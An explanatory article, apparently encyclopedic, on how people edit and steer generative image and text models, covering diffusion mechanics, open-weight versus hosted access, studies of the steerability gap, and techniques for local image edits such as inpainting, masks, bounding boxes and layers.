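# Editing and steering generative models: open weights and human control

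## What can be edited, and by whom

A generative model is a trained computer system that produces new text, images, sound or video from an input, usually a written request called a prompt. Users once accepted or rejected the output whole, but they increasingly revise it part by part. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that users make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, and it advertises "more control over editing rounds" as a main feature of the new version.

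"Editing" can mean changing a finished picture, changing how the model produces one, or changing the model itself. Whether a user can change the model depends heavily on whether it runs on a company's computers or the user's own. A change that gives the user more control can also take control from the developer that trained the model, so whether editing gives people control has to be answered separately for the user, the developer and the public.

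### How an image model turns noise into a picture

*VINO* (2026), a paper on a combined image and video generator, notes that diffusion models are the usual base for image editing. They work by removing noise. During training, software adds a known amount of random noise to a real picture, and a neural network estimates that noise. The training procedure then reduces the error by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units act on one another. After enough pictures, the network can estimate the noise in almost any image, even pure noise. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network estimates, until a clean image is left.

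Running diffusion pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reported that training the most powerful diffusion models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days of work for a single graphics processor, and that making one picture took 25 to 1,000 runs through the network. To reduce this, they first used an encoder to shrink the image to a much smaller grid of numbers that keeps what the eye notices and drops most of the rest. The set of all such grids is the latent space. The model adds and removes noise in this space, and a decoder then turns the clean grid back into pixels in one pass. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells, with 64 times fewer positions to compute.

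The network uses the prompt at every step. A text encoder turns the words into a list of vectors. Cross-attention then scores how well each position in the image grid matches each vector, and mixes in information from the text in proportion to the scores. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, y)‖², where ε is the noise that the software added and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, given the noisy grid z, the step t (which sets the amount of noise) and the prompt y.

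A random-number generator produces the starting noise, and the seed is the number that initializes the generator. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, the software will normally reproduce the same picture. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* that the same prompt may give a different picture with another seed, and that a user who has a particular image in mind typically cannot know which seed would lead to it.

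*VDE Bench* (2026), a benchmark for editing images of documents, traces the development of these models from the first denoising models to newer versions built on transformers (the type of network behind language models) and to flow matching. In flow matching, the network predicts a direction between noise and image, and the software follows it backwards, from noise to image. This can be very fast. FLUX.2 klein, the editor that Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) used in *ACEdit*, turns pure noise into a clean image in four steps.

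Each step of the procedure recomputes the whole grid. The basic method does not separate the line of text at the bottom of a picture from the sky at the top, so editing only one of them requires extra mechanisms or extra training.

### How a language model writes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, but not on those after it. If someone corrects a word by hand in the middle of a finished text, the later words stay the same, even though they were generated to follow the original word.

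Image generators can use either method. OpenAI has described the image generation it built into its general model GPT-4o in March 2025 as autoregressive, meaning that the model builds the picture in sequence, with each piece depending on the earlier ones. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* contrasts this with the diffusion used in Midjourney and in OpenAI's own earlier DALL-E. The two kinds can look the same to the person editing, because both take a prompt and return a picture.

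### The output, the run and the model

Suppose the organiser of a street festival asks an image model for a poster. The layout and colours are good, but the poster has the date as 21 June instead of 12 June. She has three ways to deal with the error.

She can correct the date on the finished poster, which is called output editing. She might cover the digits in a graphics program, or give the poster back to a model with an instruction to correct the date and change nothing else. Developers now advertise this ability. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI offers a poster template and promises that users can update a single element, such as a piece of copy, without changing the composition around it. Ideogram's November 2026 model lets users add a mask, which marks the area where the change belongs. When a model makes the correction, it carries out a new generation run with the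 old poster as part of its input, so it may alter things she liked. Even a perfect repair fixes only that poster, and the digits may be swapped again in the next one.

Or she can leave the bad poster alone and generate another with a better instruction, perhaps one that puts the exact date line in quotation marks. This is steering, which means influencing what the model produces in a given run without changing its weights. People usually steer with prompts, but those with deeper access can also adjust the model's internal signals as it runs. A new seed would probably change the poster's layout, because it changes the starting noise. Keeping the old seed may not preserve the layout either, because the changed prompt affects every step from the first one on. Researchers use the term steerability for whether users can get a model to produce the result they want, which is a separate question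 from whether the model is able to produce it.

If a model keeps misprinting dates on posters, someone with access to its weights can try to repair it. They can train it further on posters with correct dates, which is called fine-tuning, or alter the weights more directly. Both are forms of model editing, and the change affects every later run of that copy, whoever starts it. Dorfman and colleagues needed only about 4.4 hours of training on a single graphics processor to change how FLUX.2 klein behaves over long series of edits. But the weights that produce dates also help produce other output, so correcting the dates may make the model worse at something nobody thought to check.

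Carnegie Mellon University's Generative Intelligence Lab makes a similar distinction, treating helping creators control a model's outputs and letting them rewrite "the rules of models" as separate research questions. Repainting a poster changes one poster and improving a prompt changes one run, while retraining changes every poster the model makes afterwards, including those for people who never asked for the change.

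These possibilities arrived at different times. The early text-driven editors that Dorfman and colleagues describe worked on generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by competing against a second network trained to spot fakes. Researchers edited a picture by moving its position in the generator's latent space, using a model that links images to text to find the direction. Diffusion models could handle a wider range of scenes, and researchers learned to edit with them by adding noise to an existing picture and removing it under a new prompt, or by changing the attention between words and image. From 2022 on, developers trained editors directly on examples that pair a picture and an instruction with the desired result, so that a user could write what to change. General models then began to replace separate editors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes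 a general model that can both generate images and transform existing ones. By the autumn of 2026 it was ordinary for one model to do both, as the current image models of OpenAI and Ideogram do, along with Qwen-Image-2.1 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### Hosted, open-weight and open-source models

The festival organiser's options for dealing with a faulty model depend on where its weights are. The weights hold nearly everything the model learned in training, and anyone who has them, along with enough computing power and the code to run them, has a working copy. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Nearly everyone who edits a model therefore starts with one that somebody else trained.

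A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, with examples, several levels of access between a model that nobody outside the company can use and one released with all its ingredients. Outsiders can do different things at each level.

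| Access for outsiders | Example | What they can edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flamingo (Google) | Only outputs that the developer publishes |
| App | Midjourney v7 | Outputs, and runs as far as the app's controls allow |
| Programming interface | Claude 4 | The same, from their own software |
| Interface that includes fine-tuning | GPT-5 | Also the model's behaviour, on the provider's computers and terms |
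| Downloadable weights | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | Outputs, runs and the model itself |
| Weights, training data and code | BLOOM | All of these, and the training process as well |

In software, "open source" means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program and gets the source code needed to do so. Companies and journalists often apply the term to any downloadable model, as in TechNode's headline *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Most downloadable models don't meet the software definition, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data or training code. Some developers also attach licences that restrict use, as Meta does with its Llama models.

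People disagree about how much a developer must release for a model to count as open source. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition for software, requires the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Other data, such as medical records, may stay private if the developer describes it in detail. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Pythia, OLMo and T5, among others, met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the definition terrible. He argues that a neural network gets its programming from its training data, so the data is the source code, and a definition that lets developers keep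 it secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the original data, and that a stricter rule would exclude open source AI from fields like medicine.

The Initiative has the stronger argument about editing. To fix a model that misprints dates, the organiser needs its weights and some correct posters, but not the millions of pictures it was first trained on. Schneier's objection matters when someone asks where the fault came from or what else the model learned. A person with only the weights has to investigate these questions by testing the model, because they can't check the training data.

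### Control for whom

Users, developers and the public all have a stake in who can edit what. User control is the power of the person using a model to direct, correct or stop it. Developer control is the same power held by the company that made the model. Public oversight is the same power held by authorities and outsiders, such as regulators, courts and independent researchers.

In October 2026 the German company Black Forest Labs released a model with 5.6 billion weights that generates and edits images. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes two ways to get access to it, through the company's programming interface or as a download under the company's own licence, with a base version meant for fine-tuning.

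Suppose this model is the one that swaps the digits. An organiser who uses the hosted version can repaint her poster or try another prompt, but for a lasting fix she has to wait for the company to repair the model. Every customer of the hosted version then gets the repair at once. An organiser who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune her copy right away, without sending an unannounced programme to anyone else's server, and keep the result for as long as she likes. Black Forest Labs can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make her install it or recall the copies already downloaded. The download gives users more control and the developer less, but only when users have suitable hardware and some skill. An organiser who has neither may well be able to do more with the hosted version.

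Open weights make public oversight harder in some ways and easier in others. A company that hosts a model can check its inputs and outputs. OpenAI, for example, screens prompts and images in ChatGPT Images 2.5 and marks the results with metadata and an invisible watermark. An authority that wants such checks changed knows which company to approach. Someone running a downloaded model can leave them out, which matters little for a festival date but a good deal for a forged official notice. But outside researchers can examine a downloaded model's internals without its maker's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts safety research and the spreading of power among the benefits of open weights, and in the same passage calls managing their risks "fundamentally challenging".

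## Whether users can reach the output they want

The festival organiser may fail to get the poster she wants because the model can't produce it, or because she never finds the prompt that would produce it. Tests of generative models mostly address the first problem, by scoring how realistic or varied a model's pictures are. Vafa and colleagues developed a way to measure the second problem separately.

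### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

Their framework gives each user a reward function, r, which scores every conceivable output by how well it serves that user's purpose. Let X be the set of all conceivable outputs and S the set that a given model can produce. Then r\*(X) is the highest score that anything could get, r\*(S) is the highest score among the model's possible outputs, and r(h) is the score of the output that the user ends up with. The shortfall has two parts:

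r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

Suppose the organiser's ideal poster scores 10. The best poster the model could make, with any prompt and any seed, scores 8, perhaps because the model always gets the town hall slightly wrong. After an hour of prompting, she has a poster that scores 5. The producibility gap is 2 and the steerability gap is 3. Better training could reduce the producibility gap without helping her. If a new model raises the best possible score to 9 and she still ends up with a 5, the producibility gap falls to 1 and the steerability gap rises to 4.

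A model that always returned the same image would be perfectly steerable, because every user would get the best output it can produce, but it would be useless to nearly everyone. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a milder version of this tradeoff with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which normally has more than 4 billion possible seeds. When they restricted it to one, two or three seeds, users came closer to the images they were aiming for, but the model became worse at matching images from other models. A steerability score is therefore hard to interpret without a producibility score.

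### Asking people to reproduce an image

The steerability gap is hard to measure directly because a researcher can't see what a user has in mind or search everything a model might produce for the best match. Vafa and colleagues got around both problems by generating an image with a model and asking a user to reproduce it with the same model. The researcher then knows the goal and knows that the model can produce it, so any difference between the user's image and the target is a failure of steering. An earlier experiment, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), had 2,059 people each copy one of 15 target images with a version of OpenAI's DALL-E. The targets did not depend on which version a person used, so a poor copy could have come from the model's limits or from a failure of steering.

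Vafa and colleagues made each goal image by giving a model a random caption from a large collection. A user then saw the image and had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting, seeing the result after each attempt. Other people rated the copies. The study covered 10 image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Flux. In all, 277 people worked on 554 goal images, and the researchers collected 18,550 ratings.

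The raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They said they would be very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. These figures include first attempts, but the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Luma Labs' Photon-flash.

When a model's image misses the user's goal, the user may have described the goal badly or the model may have followed the description badly. To help separate these causes, raters saw a prompt with two images, the goal and the one the model had made from that prompt, and judged which image the prompt described better. They chose the goal in 54% of cases for first attempts and 62% for fifth attempts. So in most cases the model had failed to follow a prompt that pointed to the right picture.

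*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* explains that, by default, OpenAI's programming interface for DALL-E 3 had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before the image model received it. Users couldn't see the rewritten prompt, so someone who changed one word couldn't tell how that changed what the image model received.

Users made no better copies when Vafa and colleagues repeated the test and let them choose the random seed, in the eight models that allow it. Average similarity to the goal was 0.674 with a choice of seed and 0.672 without, as scored by DreamSim, a neural network that imitates human judgements of how alike two images are.

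### Learning to prompt, or just trying again

Users' best attempts scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first ones. Some of that gain could come from simply having more tries, since the best of five will usually beat the first even if the user learns nothing. To estimate how much, Vafa and colleagues took the first prompts of 100 users and had GPT-4o write variations of them without seeing the goal image or any of the results. With four variations, as many rewrites as the users had, the best image achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 it achieved 87%.

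Still, about half of the users' improvement remains after allowing for the same number of blind tries, which suggests that they learned something. The blind rewrites also weren't purely random. The researchers asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" versions, and extra detail may help with almost any picture. They also used the goal image to pick the best result, as a person would by eye.

Being able to pick from several variations seems to matter a great deal. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) tested software that improves a user's first prompt once, without asking questions. In simulations, it made little difference because it could only work with what the user had already written. A single unguided variation is right mostly by luck, but twenty are useful to someone who can look through them and recognise the right one. One participant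 in the study, who had written prompts by hand, complained, "I had to try many variants; long prompts made results worse."

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller study of five language models. Each model had rewritten news headlines in a particular style, and 62 people tried to get the models to reproduce 118 of these headlines. They could see the target headline but couldn't use any word that appeared only in it. Raters were very satisfied with about 18% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, which is no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the image study because the word restriction kept people from typing the headline they wanted. Still, it suggests that people have trouble conveying a style to a language model by describing it.

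### Choosing instead of describing

If prompts are a poor way to describe a picture, users might do better by choosing between pictures. Vafa and colleagues built a method for this, which they call image steering. The user writes one prompt and gets an image. The software then shows two variants, and the user either picks one or keeps the current image. The session ends after four rounds, and the user never rewrites the prompt.

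The variants come from changes to the starting noise. If z is the noise behind the current image and ε is fresh random noise, the software computes

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

and generates a new image from z′. The number s sets how different the variant will be. At s = 0.1 the new noise is 0.99 times the old noise plus 0.11 times the fresh noise, so the picture should change only a little. At s = 1 nothing of the old noise is left. The division keeps the overall strength of the noise constant, so that the model still gets the kind of input it learned to work with.

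A good value for s is not obvious, because large changes may help while the picture is far from the goal but ruin it once it is close. *The Steerability of Generative Models*, a master's thesis by Bentley (2025), chooses s with reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. The thesis calls this approach Reinforcement Learning for Human Steering. The software ran 60,000 practice sessions with a simulated user who always chose the image closest to the goal according to DreamSim. For each of the four rounds, it tracked how well ten values of s had worked and tried the promising and little-tested ones more often. The training did not change the image model.

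Five hundred people then tested three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some goal images came from ordinary captions, and others showed abstract tile patterns, which are particularly hard to describe.

| Method | Ordinary images: sessions that improved | Ordinary images: average gain | Tile patterns: sessions that improved | Tile patterns: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 55% | 0.025 | 56% | 0.029 |
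| Choosing variants, random differences | 62% | 0.040 | 67% | 0.053 |
| Choosing variants, learned differences | 74% | 0.053 | 71% | 0.072 |

For both kinds of image, the average gain in DreamSim similarity from the first image to the last was more than twice as large with learned differences as with prompt rewriting.

The comparison somewhat favours image steering. People who chose variants could keep a good image, while those who rewrote prompts were judged by their last attempt even if an earlier one was better. The steering software was also trained with DreamSim as the reward, and DreamSim was then used for the final score. The advantage may be smaller with better models. In the main study, where users could only rewrite prompts but had newer models, similarity rose by 0.056 between the first and fifth attempts. Image steering with learned differences achieved about the same gain on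 ordinary images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the goal images and the people were different.

Image steering needs a model with accessible internals. The programming interfaces in the main study take a prompt, and in most cases a seed, and return a picture. They don't let users take the noise behind a particular picture and mix a little fresh noise into it. The researchers therefore ran Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model, on their own server with eight graphics processors. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a generative model as a set of nested processes, with the conversation between user and model on the outside and the step-by-step production of a single output further in. A prompt acts on the outer process, while image steering also acts on an inner one. A company that hosts a model could build image steering into its product, but its customers can't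 add it themselves.

Users can also make choices entirely through prompts. In the system that Wen and colleagues built, a user types a short prompt, such as "an app icon for hiking", and gets a multiple-choice question with a sample picture for each answer. For the hiking icon, the question might be whether the main element should be a mountain, a backpack or a pair of boots. The system makes all the samples with the same seed and settings, so they differ mainly in that feature. A language model later turns the chosen answers into a detailed prompt. In one session, a 21-word description of a bedroom grew to 160 words.

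To choose its next question, the software estimates how uncertain it is about the user's answer and multiplies this by how much the feature matters to the picture. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the estimated probability of each answer. If two answers are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 90%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. For a summer festival poster, it is therefore more useful to ask the organiser whether she wants a drawing or a photograph than whether the poster should look cheerful.

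In a trial with 128 people pursuing their own design ideas, those who used the multiple-choice system rated the match between intention and result at 21.8 out of 28, which was 19.8% higher than the 18.2 given by those who wrote prompts by hand. They did not report a higher workload. Among those who wrote prompts by hand, people who used image generators at least weekly gave higher ratings than the rest (19.7 against 17.6). This may mean that people learn to prompt over months, even if they learn little in five attempts, but a difference of this size could still be chance. Experience made no difference among those who used the multiple-choice system.

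These ratings are weaker evidence than the copying test, because the participants judged their own results against goals that nobody else could see. But the system doesn't need access to a model's weights or noise, so users of hosted models may also get much of the benefit of choosing.

### Evidence from newer models

All ten image models in the main study date from 2024 or earlier, and users could steer them only with text. Vafa and colleagues did not test masks or instruction-based editing, which are now common, so the 60% figure is limited evidence about today's products. In the copying test, every attempt produced a new picture, so a user who corrected the boat might lose a sky that was already right. An editor that keeps the sky lets users build on what they have. The 2026 studies don't repeat the copying test with current image models, but they help explain why steering fails and assess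 whether it has become easier.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used a script to write the prompts, so the results didn't depend on human wording. The script asked three small language models for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each miss, it told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal, and gave the requested and actual scores. Few users would give such exact feedback. Even so, none of the models could reach the full range of formality within five turns if the first prompt contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still couldn't. The stories often overshot the requested level.

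A model may be able to produce an output that doesn't appear in a few tries, so Cheng and colleagues calculated how many tries are enough. If there are N levels, and p is the lowest probability that matters, then a sample of ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) conversations will include every level at least that probable, with confidence 1 − δ. (The sample must also contain at least N conversations.) For ten levels, a p of 5% and 95% confidence, this requires 104 conversations from each starting point. An unusual prompt may still produce a level that never appears in the sample, but ordinary prompts rarely will.

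Larger models did better, but by less than one might expect. The largest model Cheng and colleagues tried on this task, a version of Qwen with 14 billion weights, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random guessing would miss by 0.33. Image models had similar trouble with simple requests. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best one was typically off by three or four, and placing an object in a given corner was even harder. These models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. But the study shows that clear instructions aren't always enough, which fits what Vafa and colleagues' raters saw when they compared prompts with pictures.

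In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied the errors language models make when rewriting a text. They scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and gave models template instructions such as to make the text slightly more formal. They split the error into miscalibration, which means changing the requested quality too much or too little, and side effects, which are changes in qualities the user didn't ask to change.

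Suppose the organiser has a press release that scores 0.5 for both difficulty and formality, and she wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. It made half of the requested change, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The text moved a total distance of √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224. The 0.2 rise in formality was at right angles to the change she wanted, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.224 ≈ 0.89, where zero is ideal.

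Among the Llama models, typical miscalibration fell from 0.67 with 8 billion weights to 0.46 with 70 billion. Side effects hardly improved, and the best model still had a typical side-effect score of 0.72. Chang and colleagues saw the same pattern in models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When they asked for a harder text without mentioning formality, the model tended to make it more formal too. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem, even when they added an order to change nothing else.

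Generating many versions and keeping the one with the smallest error did work, so the models could produce good rewrites but usually didn't. This is a steerability gap in the sense of Vafa and colleagues, and it arose without clumsy human prompting. However, the software knew the target scores and could check every version, while a person would have to read them all. On a simpler task with two qualities, further training with reinforcement learning did about as well as picking the best of 128 versions, but some side effects remained.

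*PaperBanana-Interact* (Wu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer image models and reports the most encouraging results. Software checked each diagram against a list of about 12 requirements and asked for up to three missing ones per turn. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 met 25% of the requirements in its first drafts and 88.5% after up to five rounds of revision, although the overall quality of the diagrams fell. About 71% of new requests succeeded in the turn they were made. A current model can thus bring a user much closer to the output they want, at least if the user can describe each missing item.

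Wu and colleagues also had 14 researchers create a diagram for one of their own papers. All of them asked for changes to the first draft, and 12 rated the final version higher. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.2 out of 5. The group was small, all of them worked for the same organisation, and they gave both ratings at the end of the session. In interviews, nine of the 14 said that the first draft had shaped or changed their idea of how the diagram should look. This is a problem for the idea of a steerability gap, which assumes that the user's goal stays the same. Some of the rise in satisfaction may have come from the researchers shifting their goals towards what the model produced.

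## Changing one part of an image and keeping the rest

The festival organiser wants to change the date in her image from 21 June to 12 June and keep everything else the same. Researchers call this a local edit. It is easy in a graphics program, which changes only the pixels she edits. An image model generates every pixel again, so the hard part is keeping the rest of the picture unchanged.

### Why a small request redraws the whole picture

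One way to edit a picture is to add noise and have a diffusion model remove it under a new prompt. Adding more noise allows a larger change. Suppose someone wants to change the digits in a picture of a crowd with lanterns. If they add only a little noise, the old digits still show through and the model restores them. Adding a lot lets the digits change, but it also wipes out the lanterns and the faces in the crowd, which the model fills in with plausible replacements. *SR-Edit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes unwanted changes to this noisy start, because the noise covers the whole image while the request concerns only part of it.

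Newer editors also take the original picture as an input, so they can copy from it. In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how well Qwen-Image-Edit, an open-weight editor from Alibaba, does this. They ran it on 1,053 edits from MagicBrush, a dataset in which each edit comes with an original picture, an instruction, a hand-drawn mask around the area to change, and a target picture of the intended result. They then compared the pixels outside the mask before and after each edit.

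The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher ratio means a closer match. In a part of the picture that nobody had asked to change, the editor reached 12.1 decibels. This corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white.

The number probably overstates what a viewer would notice. If an editor redraws a street a few pixels to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the street looks the same. The test pictures were also small, at 512 by 512 pixels. At 1,024 by 1,024, the size at which Qwen-Image-Edit works best, the ratio rose to 22.3 decibels (a typical difference of about 0.08) on a sample of 160 edits.

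Wang and colleagues used the same collection to measure where a Qwen editor changes an image. Pixels inside the marked area changed on average only 2.3 times as much as those outside it, or 7.7 times as much when the researchers ignored the faintest changes. The requested edits formed compact patches, while the changes elsewhere were mostly weak and scattered. So the editor usually changes the right area most, but it also slightly alters almost everything else. These slight changes can ruin a face or a line of small print, though they hardly matter in a meadow.

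### Repainting inside a mask

Inpainting limits the change to an area that the user marks. The mask is a map with the value 1 where the picture may change and 0 everywhere else. In a common version of the method, the model processes the whole grid at each step as usual. The software then discards the result outside the mask and puts the original back:

z ← m · z_model + (1 − m) · z_original

Here m is the mask, z_model is the grid the model has just produced, and z_original is the original picture's grid with noise added to match the current step. The model's input includes the real surroundings at every step, which helps it match their colours and lettering. Developers have also trained models specifically for inpainting, such as FLUX.1 Fill, which takes the mask as an input.

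Suppose the poster measures 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and has "Sunday 21 June" in a strip of 400 by 64 pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, the strip covers 50 by 8 cells, or 400 of the 16,384 cells in the grid. The organiser masks the strip and asks for "Friday 12 June" in the same white letters. The model generates the new letters and the evening sky behind them, and the software restores the other 97.6% of the grid at every step.

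A designer who changes the date on a poster has to mask the whole line, because masking only the digits can leave the wrong weekday. *Pixels or Code* (2026), a benchmark for editing structured images, scores these additional changes separately from the one the user requested, because one local instruction can require several coordinated updates.

Reflections and shadows cause a similar problem. If the poster shows the date as a neon sign above a wet street, the sign's reflection lies outside the mask and will still show 21 June after the edit. A bigger mask would include the reflection, but it would also let the model redraw the paving and anyone standing on it. Jiang and colleagues allowed changes within eight pixels of each mask for shadows and reflections, which is enough for a soft edge but not for a long evening shadow.

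Inpainting in latent space doesn't keep the rest of the image exactly the same either, because the decoder can't recover the fine detail that the encoder dropped. The sky at the top of the poster may come back slightly different even though the software restored its part of the grid every time.

### Pasting the original pixels back

To keep the rest of the image unchanged, software can copy the original pixels over the edited picture everywhere outside the mask. It uses the same formula as for inpainting but applies it only once, to the finished pixels. This method works with any editor, including a hosted one, because it needs only the two pictures and a mask. Outside the mask, the result matches the original bit for bit.

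The weak point is the edge of the mask. If the editor has redrawn the whole scene slightly larger, a roof line inside the mask no longer meets the same roof line outside it. A gradual transition hides small differences, but Jiang and colleagues still found visible seams. The automatic seam check they applied, calibrated on the collection's own target pictures, rejected all their composites from Qwen-Image-Edit.

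Someone also has to draw the mask. Jiang and colleagues tried to automate this with one program that finds the object named in the instruction and another that traces its outline. The automatic masks matched the hand-drawn ones poorly. On average, the area both masks covered was only 31% of the area that at least one of them covered.

Bad masks do the most harm next to faces and text. In a test of 90 edits with a face or some writing close to the area of the change, pasting through automatic masks altered the face or writing in 48% of cases. ConserveEdit, a system from the same study, checks for such damage and shrinks the mask to exclude whatever was harmed. This reduced the rate to 2%, and 53% of the edits succeeded without damage. With hand-drawn masks, simple pasting succeeded in 80%. For a poster, spending a minute drawing the mask by hand is likely to help more than using software to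 correct an automatic one.

Wang and colleagues get the mask from the model itself. Their software first makes a quick version of the edit and subtracts the original from it, pixel by pixel. It chooses the threshold that best separates large differences from small ones, removes specks, fills holes and discards patches that are too small. The remaining area becomes the mask. During the next few steps, the software pushes the rest of the picture back towards the original by adding a correction proportional to

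−λ(t) · (1 − m) · (x̂ − x_original)

where x̂ is the model's current estimate of the finished picture and λ(t) sets the strength of the push at step t. The software then estimates the mask again and repeats the process. Wang and colleagues report better preservation than with earlier automatic methods. The approach relies on the model making its largest changes in the right place. If the quick version replaces a boat that nobody mentioned, the software will treat the boat as part of the edit.

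### Editing without a mask

Some requests, such as "make it look like autumn", have no clear outline in the image because they affect the trees, the light and people's clothes. For these requests, several methods try to keep the picture recognisable through the generation process itself.

To edit a picture by inversion, the software first looks for the noise from which the model would have generated it. Some samplers add no randomness after the starting noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one picture and the software can try to work backward from the picture to the noise. It then generates a new picture from the recovered noise with a changed prompt. The new picture tends to share the old one's composition because it starts from the same noise.

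Retracing the path is only approximate. In flow matching, a generation step of size h is x_(t−h) = x_t − h·v(x_t, t), where v is the direction that the network predicts. To go backwards, the software has to find x_t from x_(t−h), but calculating v requires x_t. It uses the direction at x_(t−h) instead, which is close but not the same. These errors add up over the steps, so the model may not return quite the same picture even with the old prompt. Researchers have developed more accurate inversions, and they also reuse the original run's attention maps, which link words to areas of the picture. Wang and colleagues note that those areas reflect meaning more than exact pixels, so their edges are imprecise. Inversion might turn the summer poster into an autumn one with a similar layout, but it doesn't work well for correcting two digits.

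Instruction-trained editors learn from pairs of before-and-after pictures, each with an instruction. During training, the software adds noise to the "after" picture, and the network learns to remove the noise, given the original picture and the instruction. InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind, learned from synthetic examples, while MagicBrush used examples annotated by people.

Editing models take in the original picture in different ways. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model for both generation and editing. The model joins the original's data to the sequence that its network processes, so the network can look up any part of the original while it generates the new picture. In Qwen-Image-Edit, a vision-language model extracts what the original shows, and an encoder captures what it looks like (Qwen, Alibaba's model team, 2025). The first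 input helps with requests such as turning a figure around, and the second helps keep colours and textures.

These editors are convenient and can handle changes that no mask would fit. But training only makes the output resemble the examples on average, and nothing in the procedure forces pixels outside the edit to stay the same. The 12.1 decibels that Jiang and colleagues reported came from an editor of this kind.

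### Structural guides and bounding boxes

In 2023, ControlNet let Stable Diffusion users keep a picture's structure while changing its appearance. A program extracts a simplified map from the original picture, such as its edges, the distance of each point from the camera, or a stick figure of a person's pose. A trainable copy of part of the network reads this map and adds its output to the signals of the original network, whose weights stay fixed. The connections between the two start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first and gradually gains influence during training.

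An edge map or a pose map preserves only the property it records, and the model generates the rest. With an edge map, the organiser could turn her photographic poster into a woodcut and keep the outline of the town hall, but the model would have to generate the colours and textures again. A pose map keeps a dancer's arms in place but not her face.

A bounding box is a rectangle that marks where something belongs. In Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image*, users can place each element of a new picture in a box or edit a finished picture one box at a time. According to Runware, which offers access to the model, users write the boxes into the prompt as a table that gives each element a name and coordinates from 0 to 1,000. A box from 300 to 700 across and 860 to 920 down would cover about 410 by 61 pixels of the organiser's poster.

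Boxes are quicker to draw than masks and easy for other software to produce, but they are less precise. A box around a sailing boat, for example, includes a good deal of water and sky. A box in a prompt is also only an instruction to the model, whereas ordinary software enforces the mask in the pasting method. Black Forest Labs promises that everything outside the box stays exactly where it was. For the smaller open-weight version, however, the company lists a separate "pixel restoration" feature in its programming interface that keeps unedited regions exactly, which suggests that the model alone does not guarantee this.

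### Layers

Professional designers rarely have to ask which pixels belong to the date, because they keep it in a layer of its own. A layer is a picture with a transparency value, α, for every pixel. Where a layer with colour F lies over a background with colour B, the viewer sees

C = αF + (1 − α)B

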